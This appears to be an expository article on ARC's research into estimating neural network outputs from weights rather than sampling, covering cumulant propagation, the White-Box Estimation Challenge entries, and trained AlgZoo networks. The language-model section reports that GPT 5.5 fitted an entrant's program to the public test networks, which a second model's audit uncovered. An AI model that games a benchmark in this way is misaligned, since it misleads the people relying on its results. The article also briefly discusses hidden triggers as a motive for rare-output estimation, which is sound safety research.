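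Factorizing reduces computation by less in practice than the factor of n suggests. Each layer adds 6n columns to A, B and C, so later layers take more computation and the total grows with the square of the depth. For K = 3, the main terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP counts are (7/3)n⁴L + 252n³L for the basic version and 30n³L² + 39n³L for the factorized one. By these counts, the factorized version needs about a fifth as many FLOPs as the basic version for a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, but more FLOPs if a network of this width has more than about 27 hidden layers.

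### What the theorems guarantee

To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues prove two results about their method, for a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, with the error averaged over random weights:

- The basic version has a mean squared error of O(ε²) and runs in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
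- If ε² is at most a constant multiple of 1/n², the factorized version achieves the same error in time O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

In both cases, ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so that a fixed K is always enough. The time limit in the first theorem is the one the matching sampling principle requires, so the theorem proves that part of the principle for this family of networks.

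The improvement is larger at some tolerances than others, because K has to be a whole number. The table leaves out constant factors and the effect of depth.

| Version | Mean squared error | Computation | Runs that sampling could afford | Runs that sampling would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1/n | n² | 1 | n |
| K = 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n | n² |
| K = 3, basic | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n² | n³ |
| K = 3, factorized | 1/n³ | n³ | n | n³ |
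| K = 4, factorized | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n² | n⁴ |

At these exact tolerances, the basic version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, and the factorized version with K of at least 3 is faster by n². If the target is slightly below 1/n², however, K = 2 is no longer accurate enough and the method must use K = 3. The basic version then takes n⁴ operations and the factorized version n³, while sampling needs only slightly more than n² runs, or about n⁴ operations. The theorems cover every tolerance, including unfavourable ones like this, so they guarantee a smaller speedup than the table shows.

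Neither theorem applies directly to ReLU, which is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe more work could extend the proofs to general activation functions under mild conditions. The theorems also do not establish how wide a network must be before the advantage appears, because the constants depend on the depth, the activation function and K. Experiments are needed to determine whether the method is useful at realistic widths.

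### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using K from 1 to 4 and five random networks for each setting. They took the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) sampled runs as the true answer. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single output, so that sampling with N runs has a scaled error of exactly 1/N.

| Hidden layers at width 256 | Factorized method compared with sampling |
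|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | falls behind sampling at K = 4 |

These factors apply equally to squared error and computation. With four hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The smallest budget, for K = 1, equals about two runs of the network. With one hidden layer, the method is exact because the values entering ReLU are exactly Gaussian.

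Some of the best results come from an "augmented" version, which tracks more of the cumulants of order K + 1 where this adds relatively little computation. All versions do poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones. The assumption that higher cumulants are small does not hold in these networks, so increasing K can make the estimate worse.

Tests with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. For these, the researchers calculated the Hermite coefficients numerically, by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. They concede that this step is arguably not "sample-free" or mechanistic and leave the question to later work, so it is still unclear exactly what counts as "mechanistic". The step hardly affects the comparison of computation, because the points are inputs to a one-dimensional function, not to the network.

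Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, because plain sampling is a weak baseline if a simple change can improve it. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces independent random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly. In one dimension, we could estimate the average of a number between 0 and 1 by dividing the range into 100 equal intervals and drawing one point from each. The mean squared error is then 10,000 times lower than with 100 independent points. In 256 dimensions, however, splitting every axis into just two halves gives 2²⁵⁶ boxes, so no practical set of points can cover them all. The experiments used scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard form of quasi-Monte Carlo, and improved on plain sampling by a factor of about 1 to 10. This gain takes little effort, but it is much smaller than the gain from Wu and colleagues' own method in networks with two hidden layers.

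The comparison uses FLOP counts for a more efficient program than the one the researchers wrote. Cumulants do not depend on the order of the neurons, so κ[X, Y, Z] and κ[Z, X, Y] are the same number. The researchers' program computes both, but the FLOP count includes only one. For the basic version's matrix steps in wide networks, leaving out these duplicates reduces the count to 39% of the operations at order three and 16% at order four.

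The method did worse when measured by running time instead of FLOPs. On Nvidia B200 processors it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says it is often slower than sampling overall. Most of the time is spent on a small share of the operations, which the program carries out inefficiently in Python. This is probably fixable, since matrix products make up nearly all of the counted work, but the current published code is unlikely to save as much time as the FLOP counts suggest.

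### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on low probability estimation. They used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They ran 205 random networks and grouped the results by the true probability of crossing the threshold.

The factorized method with K = 3 used about as many FLOPs as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error was still below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 1,000% at those probabilities, and would need more than 6 million runs to match the method's accuracy.

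The comparison also included two ways of extrapolating from the same sample. One fits a Gaussian to the values entering the threshold, much like the GLD method described earlier. The other also measures the third cumulant and uses it to correct the Gaussian estimate. Below 1/N, cumulant propagation was the most accurate, followed in order by extrapolation with the third cumulant, Gaussian extrapolation, always answering zero, and plain sampling.

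The third cumulant matters more in the tail than in the middle of a distribution. If a variable has mean 0, variance 1 and a small skewness κ₃, the first correction to its probability of exceeding t is

(κ₃/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where φ is the standard bell curve. Take a skewness of 0.025, as in the earlier example. At t = 0, the correction changes the probability by 0.3%. At t = 4.5, where the Gaussian probability is 3.4 in a million, it adds 38%. An estimate that is excellent for the average output can therefore be poor for a rare one if it ignores skewness. The experiments support this explanation, because calculating the mean and variance by propagation instead of sampling made little difference to the Gaussian estimate.

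The same formula suggests that the method stops working when t is large. The correction grows roughly as the cube of t relative to the Gaussian probability, so it eventually stops being small and higher-order terms matter too. In the tests, the method outperformed the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than estimating zero.

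This is good evidence that analysis of the weights can estimate probabilities too small to estimate with a practical number of samples. But the tests did not include importance sampling or multilevel splitting, which are the natural alternatives for rare events and can work well with Gaussian inputs. They also covered only one kind of rare event, in which a neuron in a random network reaches an unusually high value through many small contributions. A few low-order cumulants describe these contributions well. A hidden trigger that depends on a particular combination of neurons would be a much harder case.

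### Depth and trained weights

The method's main weakness on random networks is that its error grows with depth, while sampling's does not. Each layer adds some error, and later layers carry it forward. Wu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. At width 256, the measured errors roughly followed this pattern in the deeper networks.

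The conjecture is consistent with the method losing to sampling at eight layers. Going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies (L/n)⁴ by 256. It also multiplies FLOPs by about 12 for the factorized method at K = 4, but only by 3 for a single sampled run. Together, these changes reduce the method's advantage by a factor of about 1,000, which eliminates the advantage it had with two layers. A wider network would restore the lead, since the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, but someone estimating a given network can't change its width. The contest in the next section uses 32 layers, where this weakness matters much more.

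Wu and colleagues think a method that avoids sampling could have an error that does not grow with depth, but they do not have one. They also do not know how to match sampling when depth grows with width, or when width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. The theorems do not cover the second case because they allow more precision only as networks get wider. Handling correlated or non-Gaussian weights is also an open problem, as is handling input distributions known only through examples.

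A trained network violates the method's main assumption. Independent random weights make higher-order cumulants small and spread them evenly, so the choice of which ones to drop can be fixed in advance. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants large. In Hilton's earlier example of a model that misbehaves when three particular neurons are all active, the relevant cumulant is one entry among millions, and an estimator that treats such entries as small would badly underestimate the failure rate. ARC suspects that an explanation could identify which cumulants the estimator should track, and that a further algorithm could update the explanation at each training step. It expects this inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

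## An open contest between sampling and analysis of the weights

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened the problem of random networks to outsiders. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

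### The task and the score

For each network, a program has a FLOP budget large enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. The grader compares its estimates with averages over a much larger random sample, which took about 15,000 times the budget according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). A library called flopscope counts the operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In Phase 1, the first round with prizes, the score for each network was

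score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used and B the budget. Lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and gives no discount.

For plain sampling, the score hardly depends on the number of runs, because halving the runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier. One entrant measured the variance of a single output in Phase 1 at about 0.04. At that variance, sampling with the full budget gives a squared error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The grader's own sampling run came to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published write-ups. Neither the survey nor the write-ups have been peer reviewed.

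The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so a method that uses 1% of the budget scores no better than one that uses 10% and has the same error. To beat plain sampling, the method that uses 1% needs a squared error below 6.5 × 10⁻⁶.

### Three shapes of network

The organisers changed the networks between rounds. The last column below uses the main terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP counts for the version of third-order cumulant propagation (K = 3) that needs less compute. The contest's own counts may differ somewhat.

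| Round | Width | Layers | Budget in FLOPs | Depth divided by width | Cost of K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 | 0.6 budgets |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 | 1.7 budgets |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 | 4 budgets |

ARC's method was already losing its advantage over sampling at the depth used in the warm-up. The best warm-up entries appeared to combine variants of that method with learned networks that used its results as inputs.

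Phase 1 tested depth alone. If the squared error grows as (L/n)^K, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, quadrupling the number of layers multiplies it by 64 when K = 3. Sampling has no comparable problem. AIcrowd acknowledges in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

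The Phase 2 networks have the same ratio of depth to width as networks with four layers of 256 neurons, on which ARC's method was 10 to 100 times better than sampling. But full third-order propagation no longer fits the budget, while covariance propagation needs only about 3% of it. Phase 2 therefore tests whether anyone can get most of the benefit of higher cumulants without computing all of them.

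Phase 2 also has stricter rules on computation. In Phase 1, programs could compute outside flopscope, and the grader converted the extra running time into FLOPs. In Phase 2, computing outside flopscope is grounds for disqualification.

### Why propagation lost at 32 layers

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) concludes that analysing the weights cannot yet beat sampling on the Phase 1 networks, and tries to find out why.

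In his tests, covariance propagation had a squared error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ and used about 0.8% of the budget. The same amount of computation would allow about 520 sampled runs, with an error of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. Propagation was slightly more accurate at this very small budget, but only sampling would become more accurate with a larger one.

The obvious improvement is to track third-order cumulants, but Pepper calculated that this would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. He kept only those that involve at most two neurons, which reduces the number of values from 256³ to 256². In the deeper layers, this shortcut accounted for about 50% of the variation in the true values, compared with 93% for the full calculation. He then added corrections trained on 499,000 random networks. The resulting entry had an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and a score of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, three times worse than plain sampling.

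To find the cause, Pepper replaced some of the calculation's intermediate values with the true ones. Giving a simpler version the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron cut its error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The formula for passing a distribution through ReLU therefore works well when it has the right inputs, but calculating those inputs through 32 layers with little compute is difficult. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the error was 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of quasi-Monte Carlo's error with the same number of FLOPs.

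According to the census, the entrant hyojun_kwon found that an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes through each layer at nearly full size, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate. hyojun_kwon also measured the gain from ARC's K = 3 method, which was a factor of 46 with four layers but only 1.3 with 32.

Correcting one part of the calculation can also make the answer worse, because some of the errors cancel. When trim_qewas substituted the true variances and changed nothing else, a tuned method's error rose 8.5-fold. This makes experiments like Pepper's harder to interpret, since the benefit of substituting one true value depends on which other values are correct.

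Team Puffi's sampling-free entry made clear progress by replacing the full set of fourth-order cumulants with at most four patterns of variation per layer. On 30 fresh networks, it had 77% less error than third-order propagation and 48% less than fourth-order propagation, while using a small fraction of the computation that fourth-order propagation requires. Its graded error was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, still about four times that of plain sampling with the full budget.

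### Inputs spread evenly over a sphere

Several of the best documented entries run the network on carefully chosen inputs. The entrant skibidi toilet (2026) explains the approach in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*.

The contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every activation. A Gaussian input x can be written as a length r times a direction u, and the two are independent. If M is the network, then

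E[M(x)] = E[r] × E[M(u)].

The average length is known exactly (15.984 in 256 dimensions), so only the average over directions, or over the surface of a sphere, remains to be estimated. Using fixed lengths and pairing each direction with its opposite reduced the variance per point by a factor of 1.45.

The next step is to choose the directions. On a circle, the four compass points give the correct average for x², which is 1/2. For x⁴ they also give 1/2, but the true average is 3/8. Adding the four diagonal directions corrects the estimate to exactly 3/8. In 256 dimensions, a known construction gives 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions. Including the opposite of each direction makes 66,048 points, and averaging over them gives the exact result for every polynomial of degree five or less.

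The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It reorders the coordinates at random and flips some of their signs, so that the points have no fixed alignment with the network.
2. It computes the first layer and shifts each neuron's average to the exact value, ‖w‖/√(2π) for a neuron with weight vector w. It also rescales the inputs to the second layer's neurons to have their exact variances.
3. It runs 1,344 of the points through the full network and finds the neurons in each layer that are active on five or fewer of them.
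4. It runs the other 64,704 points without those neurons, which usually leaves 200 to 220 per layer, and adds a correction for the average contribution of the missing ones.
5. It averages the final activations.

Because the points form a regular pattern, the first layer takes about 1/64 of the computation of an ordinary matrix product. The second layer for the opposite points then takes little extra computation, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. On 100 fresh networks, the squared error was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 41% of the budget, for a score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of plain sampling's score.

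At least three other teams built the same set of points. The entry in *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* used the set to score 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ with 59% of the budget.

The points themselves leave little room for improvement. By skibidi toilet's measurements, terms of degree five or less account for only about 36% of the variation over the sphere, and a set that also handled degree six exactly would need at least 2.9 million points. Another entrant, kaileh57, offers a proof that, in the limit of very wide networks, no fixed set of 66,048 points with nonnegative weights could do more than 0.023% better. Any large further gain has to come from a calculation that needs less compute or from adapting the method to the particular network.

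### Correcting a sample with the weights

A sample and an analytic estimate usually err for different reasons, so an average of the two can be better than either. Suppose the analytic estimate has a squared error of a, the sample has one of b, and the errors are unrelated. Giving the analytic estimate a weight of 0.75 and the sample 0.25 results in a squared error of

0.75²a + 0.25²b.

If b is three times a, this equals 0.75a, which is 25% below the better of the two.

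*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of a Phase 2 entry, uses these weights. Its analytic part is a form of covariance propagation. Its sample pairs each random input with its negative and transforms the inputs to have exactly the right covariance. On 100 public networks of the Phase 2 shape, using 9.3% of the budget, the blend gave a result of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷, which is 24.85% below its baseline. The improvement is modest, and a fixed blend does not adapt to the particular sample drawn.

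A control variate does use that information. In Phase 1, Team Puffi combined one with the 66,048 points:

1. Propagate cumulants through the first nine layers, where this is still fairly accurate, to estimate the mean of each neuron in the ninth layer.
2. Run the chosen inputs through the network and compare their averages at that layer with the analytic means. The difference is an estimate of how unrepresentative the inputs are.
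3. Use the sampled activations to fit how such a difference carries through to the last layer.
4. Subtract 75% of the predicted effect from the final averages.

This reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% interval 8% to 26%) and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The entry used 48% of the budget and had an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A correction at an early layer provides little information about the final output, while the analytic means at a late layer are too inaccurate to correct anything. In hyojun_kwon's version, a correction at the sixth layer reduced a sampler's error by a factor of 2.4. Exact means at the second-to-last layer would have reduced it by a factor of 110.

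Replacing the end of the sampling calculation worked less well. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes a program that samples through 31 layers and calculates the last one analytically. The program scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, better than plain sampling but worse than samplers that simply averaged the final layer.

| Phase 1 method | Squared error | Budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
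| Covariance propagation | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pepper's learned propagation | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi, without sampling | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 62% | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread points (skibidi toilet) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 41% | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread points with a control variate | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 48% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

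The figures come from different sets of networks, so small differences between them mean little. On the public networks, for example, skibidi toilet scored 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, slightly better than Team Puffi.

### What entrants say about language models

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to learn how much progress models can make on a research problem with a clear numerical target. Pepper developed his entry with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 over roughly 110 experiments. Opus 5 wrote the text of the paper, and Pepper lists it as a co-author. Despite these experiments, a learned component at the centre of the program took 61% of the computation and had almost no effect on the estimates. Deleting it would have improved the score to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

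Other reports in the census are similar. The entrant andrei_bulzan used "billions of tokens" and edited no code by hand, but warned that models working in a loop get stuck producing small variations of one idea. He also suggested that so many teams arrived at similar methods because they were consulting similar models. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that nothing better exists. Another entrant, violeta, reported that GPT 5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks. This came to light when a second model audited the work. These are entrants' own accounts, and nobody has compared teams that used language models with teams that did not.

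### Results so far

AIcrowd told marius_binner in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that it would rerun up to two entries per team on newly generated networks and rank them only on those results, so the public scores do not decide the prizes. The new networks matter because the 50 behind the public leaderboard seem to be unusually easy. When Pepper drew 20,000 random sets from the larger public collection, only 0.19% were as easy.

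As of 7 October 2026, AIcrowd appears to have published no held-out results or prize decisions for either phase. When it launched Phase 2, which closes on 17 October, it said the Phase 1 re-evaluation was still in progress. A participant on its forum says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

The published methods are also a selected sample of the entries. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded Phase 1 entries and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all without a write-up. The two entries with the lowest public scores disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescoring, and neither had a published method. The best remaining score, 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, is about a fifth of Team Puffi's, and its method is also unpublished. More methods may become public, because winners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

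So far, the Phase 1 results have gone against ARC's expectation. The published sampling-free methods did worse than plain sampling, and the organisers say that sampling variants tended to do best. But most of the leading documented entries also used the weights, for example to calculate the first layer exactly or to find inactive neurons. These results are therefore evidence against avoiding sampling altogether at this depth, but not against analysing the weights.

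ARC's expectation concerns the best possible algorithms, so a few months of competition cannot refute it. There is some evidence that a sampling-free method could still win. According to trim_qewas's measurements, a program given the true means and covariances at every layer, and the third and fourth cumulants of each neuron, would score 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, less than half the best remaining public score. However, no entrant has shown how to calculate those values within the budget.

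The score-based prizes will test the expectation better than the separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, because ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new methods that avoid sampling and give less weight to those that rely on it heavily. A sampling-free winner in Phase 2 would show that such methods can compete at a larger width and a fixed budget, but it would leave the Phase 1 problem of 32 narrow layers unsolved.

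## Small trained networks that resist estimation

The contest's networks have random weights, so they contain no learned structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but it has failed to fully understand one with 432. It would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate accuracy as well as sampling does on most of the larger networks.

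### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is the first position. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one number at a time and keep a list of values, called the hidden state, that they update after each number. If the numbers are x₀, x₁, ..., the update is

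h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x_t),

starting from h(0) = 0. After the last number, the network multiplies the hidden state by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a logit for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest logit. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd weights, which gives 10 weights for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

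The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The goal is to work out from the weights how often the network is right.

### The network with ten weights

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC begins by rescaling the neurons. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. ARC uses this to turn the two input weights into +1 and −1. If a and b are the values of the two neurons, each update is then

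new a = ReLU(−pa + qb + x)

new b = ReLU(ra − sb − x),

where p and s lie between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. After the first number, a equals x₀ if x₀ is positive, b equals −x₀ if x₀ is negative, and the other neuron is zero.

Let Δ be the second position's logit minus the first's. The output weights give Δ = vb − ua for some positive u and v. The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ > x₀ and positive when x₀ > x₁. Substituting the updates gives six cases, and Δ is a linear function of the inputs in each.

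| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above rx₀ | a | u(px₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (up + vr)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| Positive | Below px₀ | b | v(rx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above sx₀ | a | u(qx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between qx₀ and sx₀ | Both | (uq + vs)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| Negative | Below qx₀ | b | v(sx₀ − x₁) |

When only one neuron is active, Δ always has the right sign. Errors can occur only when both are active, because those two pieces contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network's answer changes in the right place only if the coefficients on x₀ and x₁ are equal. In the trained network, they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

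For example, if p = s = 0.5, q = r = 1.5 and u = v = 1, all the coefficients in these two pieces are exactly 2 and the network makes no errors. If r is 1.501 instead, the coefficient on a positive x₀ rises to 2.001. For the input (1, 1.0003), Δ is then 2.001 − 2.0006 = 0.0004, which is positive, so the network picks the second position although the first number is smaller.

The error rate follows from geometry, because a pair of independent Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction from the origin. The network's answer changes along a line of slope 1 + δ instead of slope 1, where δ is about 1/2¹¹, so the network is wrong in the wedge between the two lines, which has an angle of about δ/2 radians. Each of the two pieces contains one such wedge, so the wedges together cover an angle of about δ out of a full circle of 2π. The error rate is therefore about 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or 1 in 13,000,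 which is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

The geometric estimate takes only a few operations. With 13,000 sampled runs, a sampling estimate's typical error would be as large as the error rate itself, and measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 1.3 million runs. Calculating the coefficients more precisely would make the geometric estimate exact up to rounding.

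ARC also scores the explanation by surprise accounting, starting with the facts that it had to check.

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each piece with one active neuron | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two other pieces, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. The third row arguably counts the same facts twice. In the table of pieces, for example, the product up is smaller than u exactly when p is below 1, so the total could be about 36 bits. A complete explanation should match the amount of optimisation that produced the network. ARC judges, without having measured it, that 40 bits plausibly does, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

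The analysis also shows how to build a better network by hand. Setting p, q, r and s to 1 and every output weight to +1 or −1 makes Δ equal to 2(x₀ − x₁) for every input, so the network is 100% accurate.

### Why the same method stops working

Checking every linear piece works for six pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Each new number adds a dimension to the input, and each neuron adds a boundary that can cut through every existing piece. With 16 neurons, one update can cut a piece into up to 17 parts in two dimensions, 137 in three and 697 in four. The total number of pieces is at most the product of these maximums over all the updates.

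| Neurons and numbers | Weights | Accuracy | Most linear pieces possible | ARC's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 6 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 and 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 110 | Roughly level with sampling |
| 16 and 10 | 432 | 95.3% | About 4 × 10³¹ | None that competes |

The trained networks may have far fewer pieces than these limits. But if each weight takes 32 bits, the largest of the three networks contains only 13,824 bits, so training can't have applied more optimisation than that. An explanation that used even one bit for each of a million pieces would have far too much surprise to count as a full understanding, and would take too much computation to compete with sampling.

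The size of each piece is also hard to calculate in ten dimensions. In two dimensions, a piece's share of the inputs is an angle divided by 2π. In ten, it is the share of directions that lie in several half-spaces at once, which is the problem described earlier. ARC's algorithm for that problem relies on the boundaries being random, but here training determines them.

ARC uses approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-weight network. A symmetry is a change that leaves a network's behaviour the same. In the ten-weight example with p = s, q = r and u = v, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons and reverses Δ. The six pieces then form three mirror-image pairs, so only one piece from each pair needs checking. In trained networks such symmetries hold only approximately, so using them saves computation but adds error.

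ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. It reports that both roughly match the efficiency of sampling and, with less confidence, that it more or less fully understands the network. It also used the same analysis to build a network by hand with 99.99% accuracy. The result shows that estimates based on a trained network's structure can compete with sampling, but this required detailed human analysis even though only four neurons were involved.

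### Running maxima in the network with 432 weights

For the 16-neuron network, ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the rest of the network. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

Let M be the largest number read so far, or zero if none has been positive. If n₂ + n₄ equals M before the network reads a new number x, then the update sets n₂ to M and n₄ to ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it does not. Their sum is therefore the new maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so by induction their sum equals M after every step.

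Neurons 6 and 7 use these values to compare maxima:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x).

The table follows all four neurons through the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Adding the latest number, 0.3, to n₇ gives 1.2, the maximum of the whole sequence. Adding it to n₆ gives 0.5, the maximum when the number before the latest is left out. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number two places before the latest. For example, if the next number is 0.1, neuron 1 becomes ReLU(1.2 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. Adding 0.1 gives 0.5, the maximum without the 1.2.

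These "leave-one-out" maxima contain the information the task requires, because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes the leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions and is 99% accurate.

But the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of the hand-built one. ARC's analysis covers five of the 16. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

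The hand-built network's accuracy is 3.7 percentage points higher than the trained network's, so it is a poor estimate. A sample of only 33 runs of the trained network would typically have about the same error. One run takes about 5,000 FLOPs, so 1,000 runs take about 5 million FLOPs and typically measure the trained network's accuracy to within 0.7 points.

This network is a difficult case for cumulant propagation, an obvious alternative. Reading ten numbers with 16 neurons is like passing through ten layers of width 16, which gives a depth-to-width ratio of 5/8. That is five times the ratio in the first phase of the contest, where propagation lost to sampling. The weights are also trained, and the network uses the same matrix at every step, so errors in different steps are unlikely to be independent. ARC expects a competitive estimate to require both analysis of individual neurons and the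 use of symmetries, with most of the work done by algorithm instead of by hand.

### ARC's challenge

ARC challenges researchers to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and matches random sampling in mean squared error using the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck. For example, a program that always returned 95% would usually be closer than an estimate from 1,000 random runs, without analysing the network at all.

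The method therefore has to work on many networks. The simplest test is to add enough random noise to the 432 weights to change the accuracy significantly, then average the method's squared error over the noisy copies. If noise lowered the accuracy to 70%, a method that always answered 95% would be wrong by 25 points. Training would not produce these noisy copies, however, and ARC considers it better to average over networks trained from different random seeds, though this takes more compute. A good method should also work on the five other networks with the same structure in *AlgZoo*.

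### Attempts since January

As of October 2026, no public attempt appears to meet this test. Two readers posted analyses of the 432-weight network in the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*. One approximated the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 by a linear formula in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% for some subsets. The reader who posted this analysis said it was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because it left out most of the other neurons and only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern.

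The other reader, Martin Keane, disabled neurons one at a time and found that nearly all mattered, which suggests that no small group performs the task alone. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and the output matrix converts its angle into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest comes first.

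Another participant asked Keane whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, and noted that he would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then found that the set of active neurons is fairly stable after a large input. Fixing that set makes the rest of the calculation linear, so he could combine several steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. He said he was not sure he had exactly followed the brief, and he did not give an accuracy estimate or compare errors with sampling.

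Keane's formula for the final state describes how the network reaches a correct answer, but it cannot predict the error rate because it uses only the largest two numbers. The network gets 4.7% of ordinary inputs wrong. When Keane set the other eight numbers to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors must depend on those eight.

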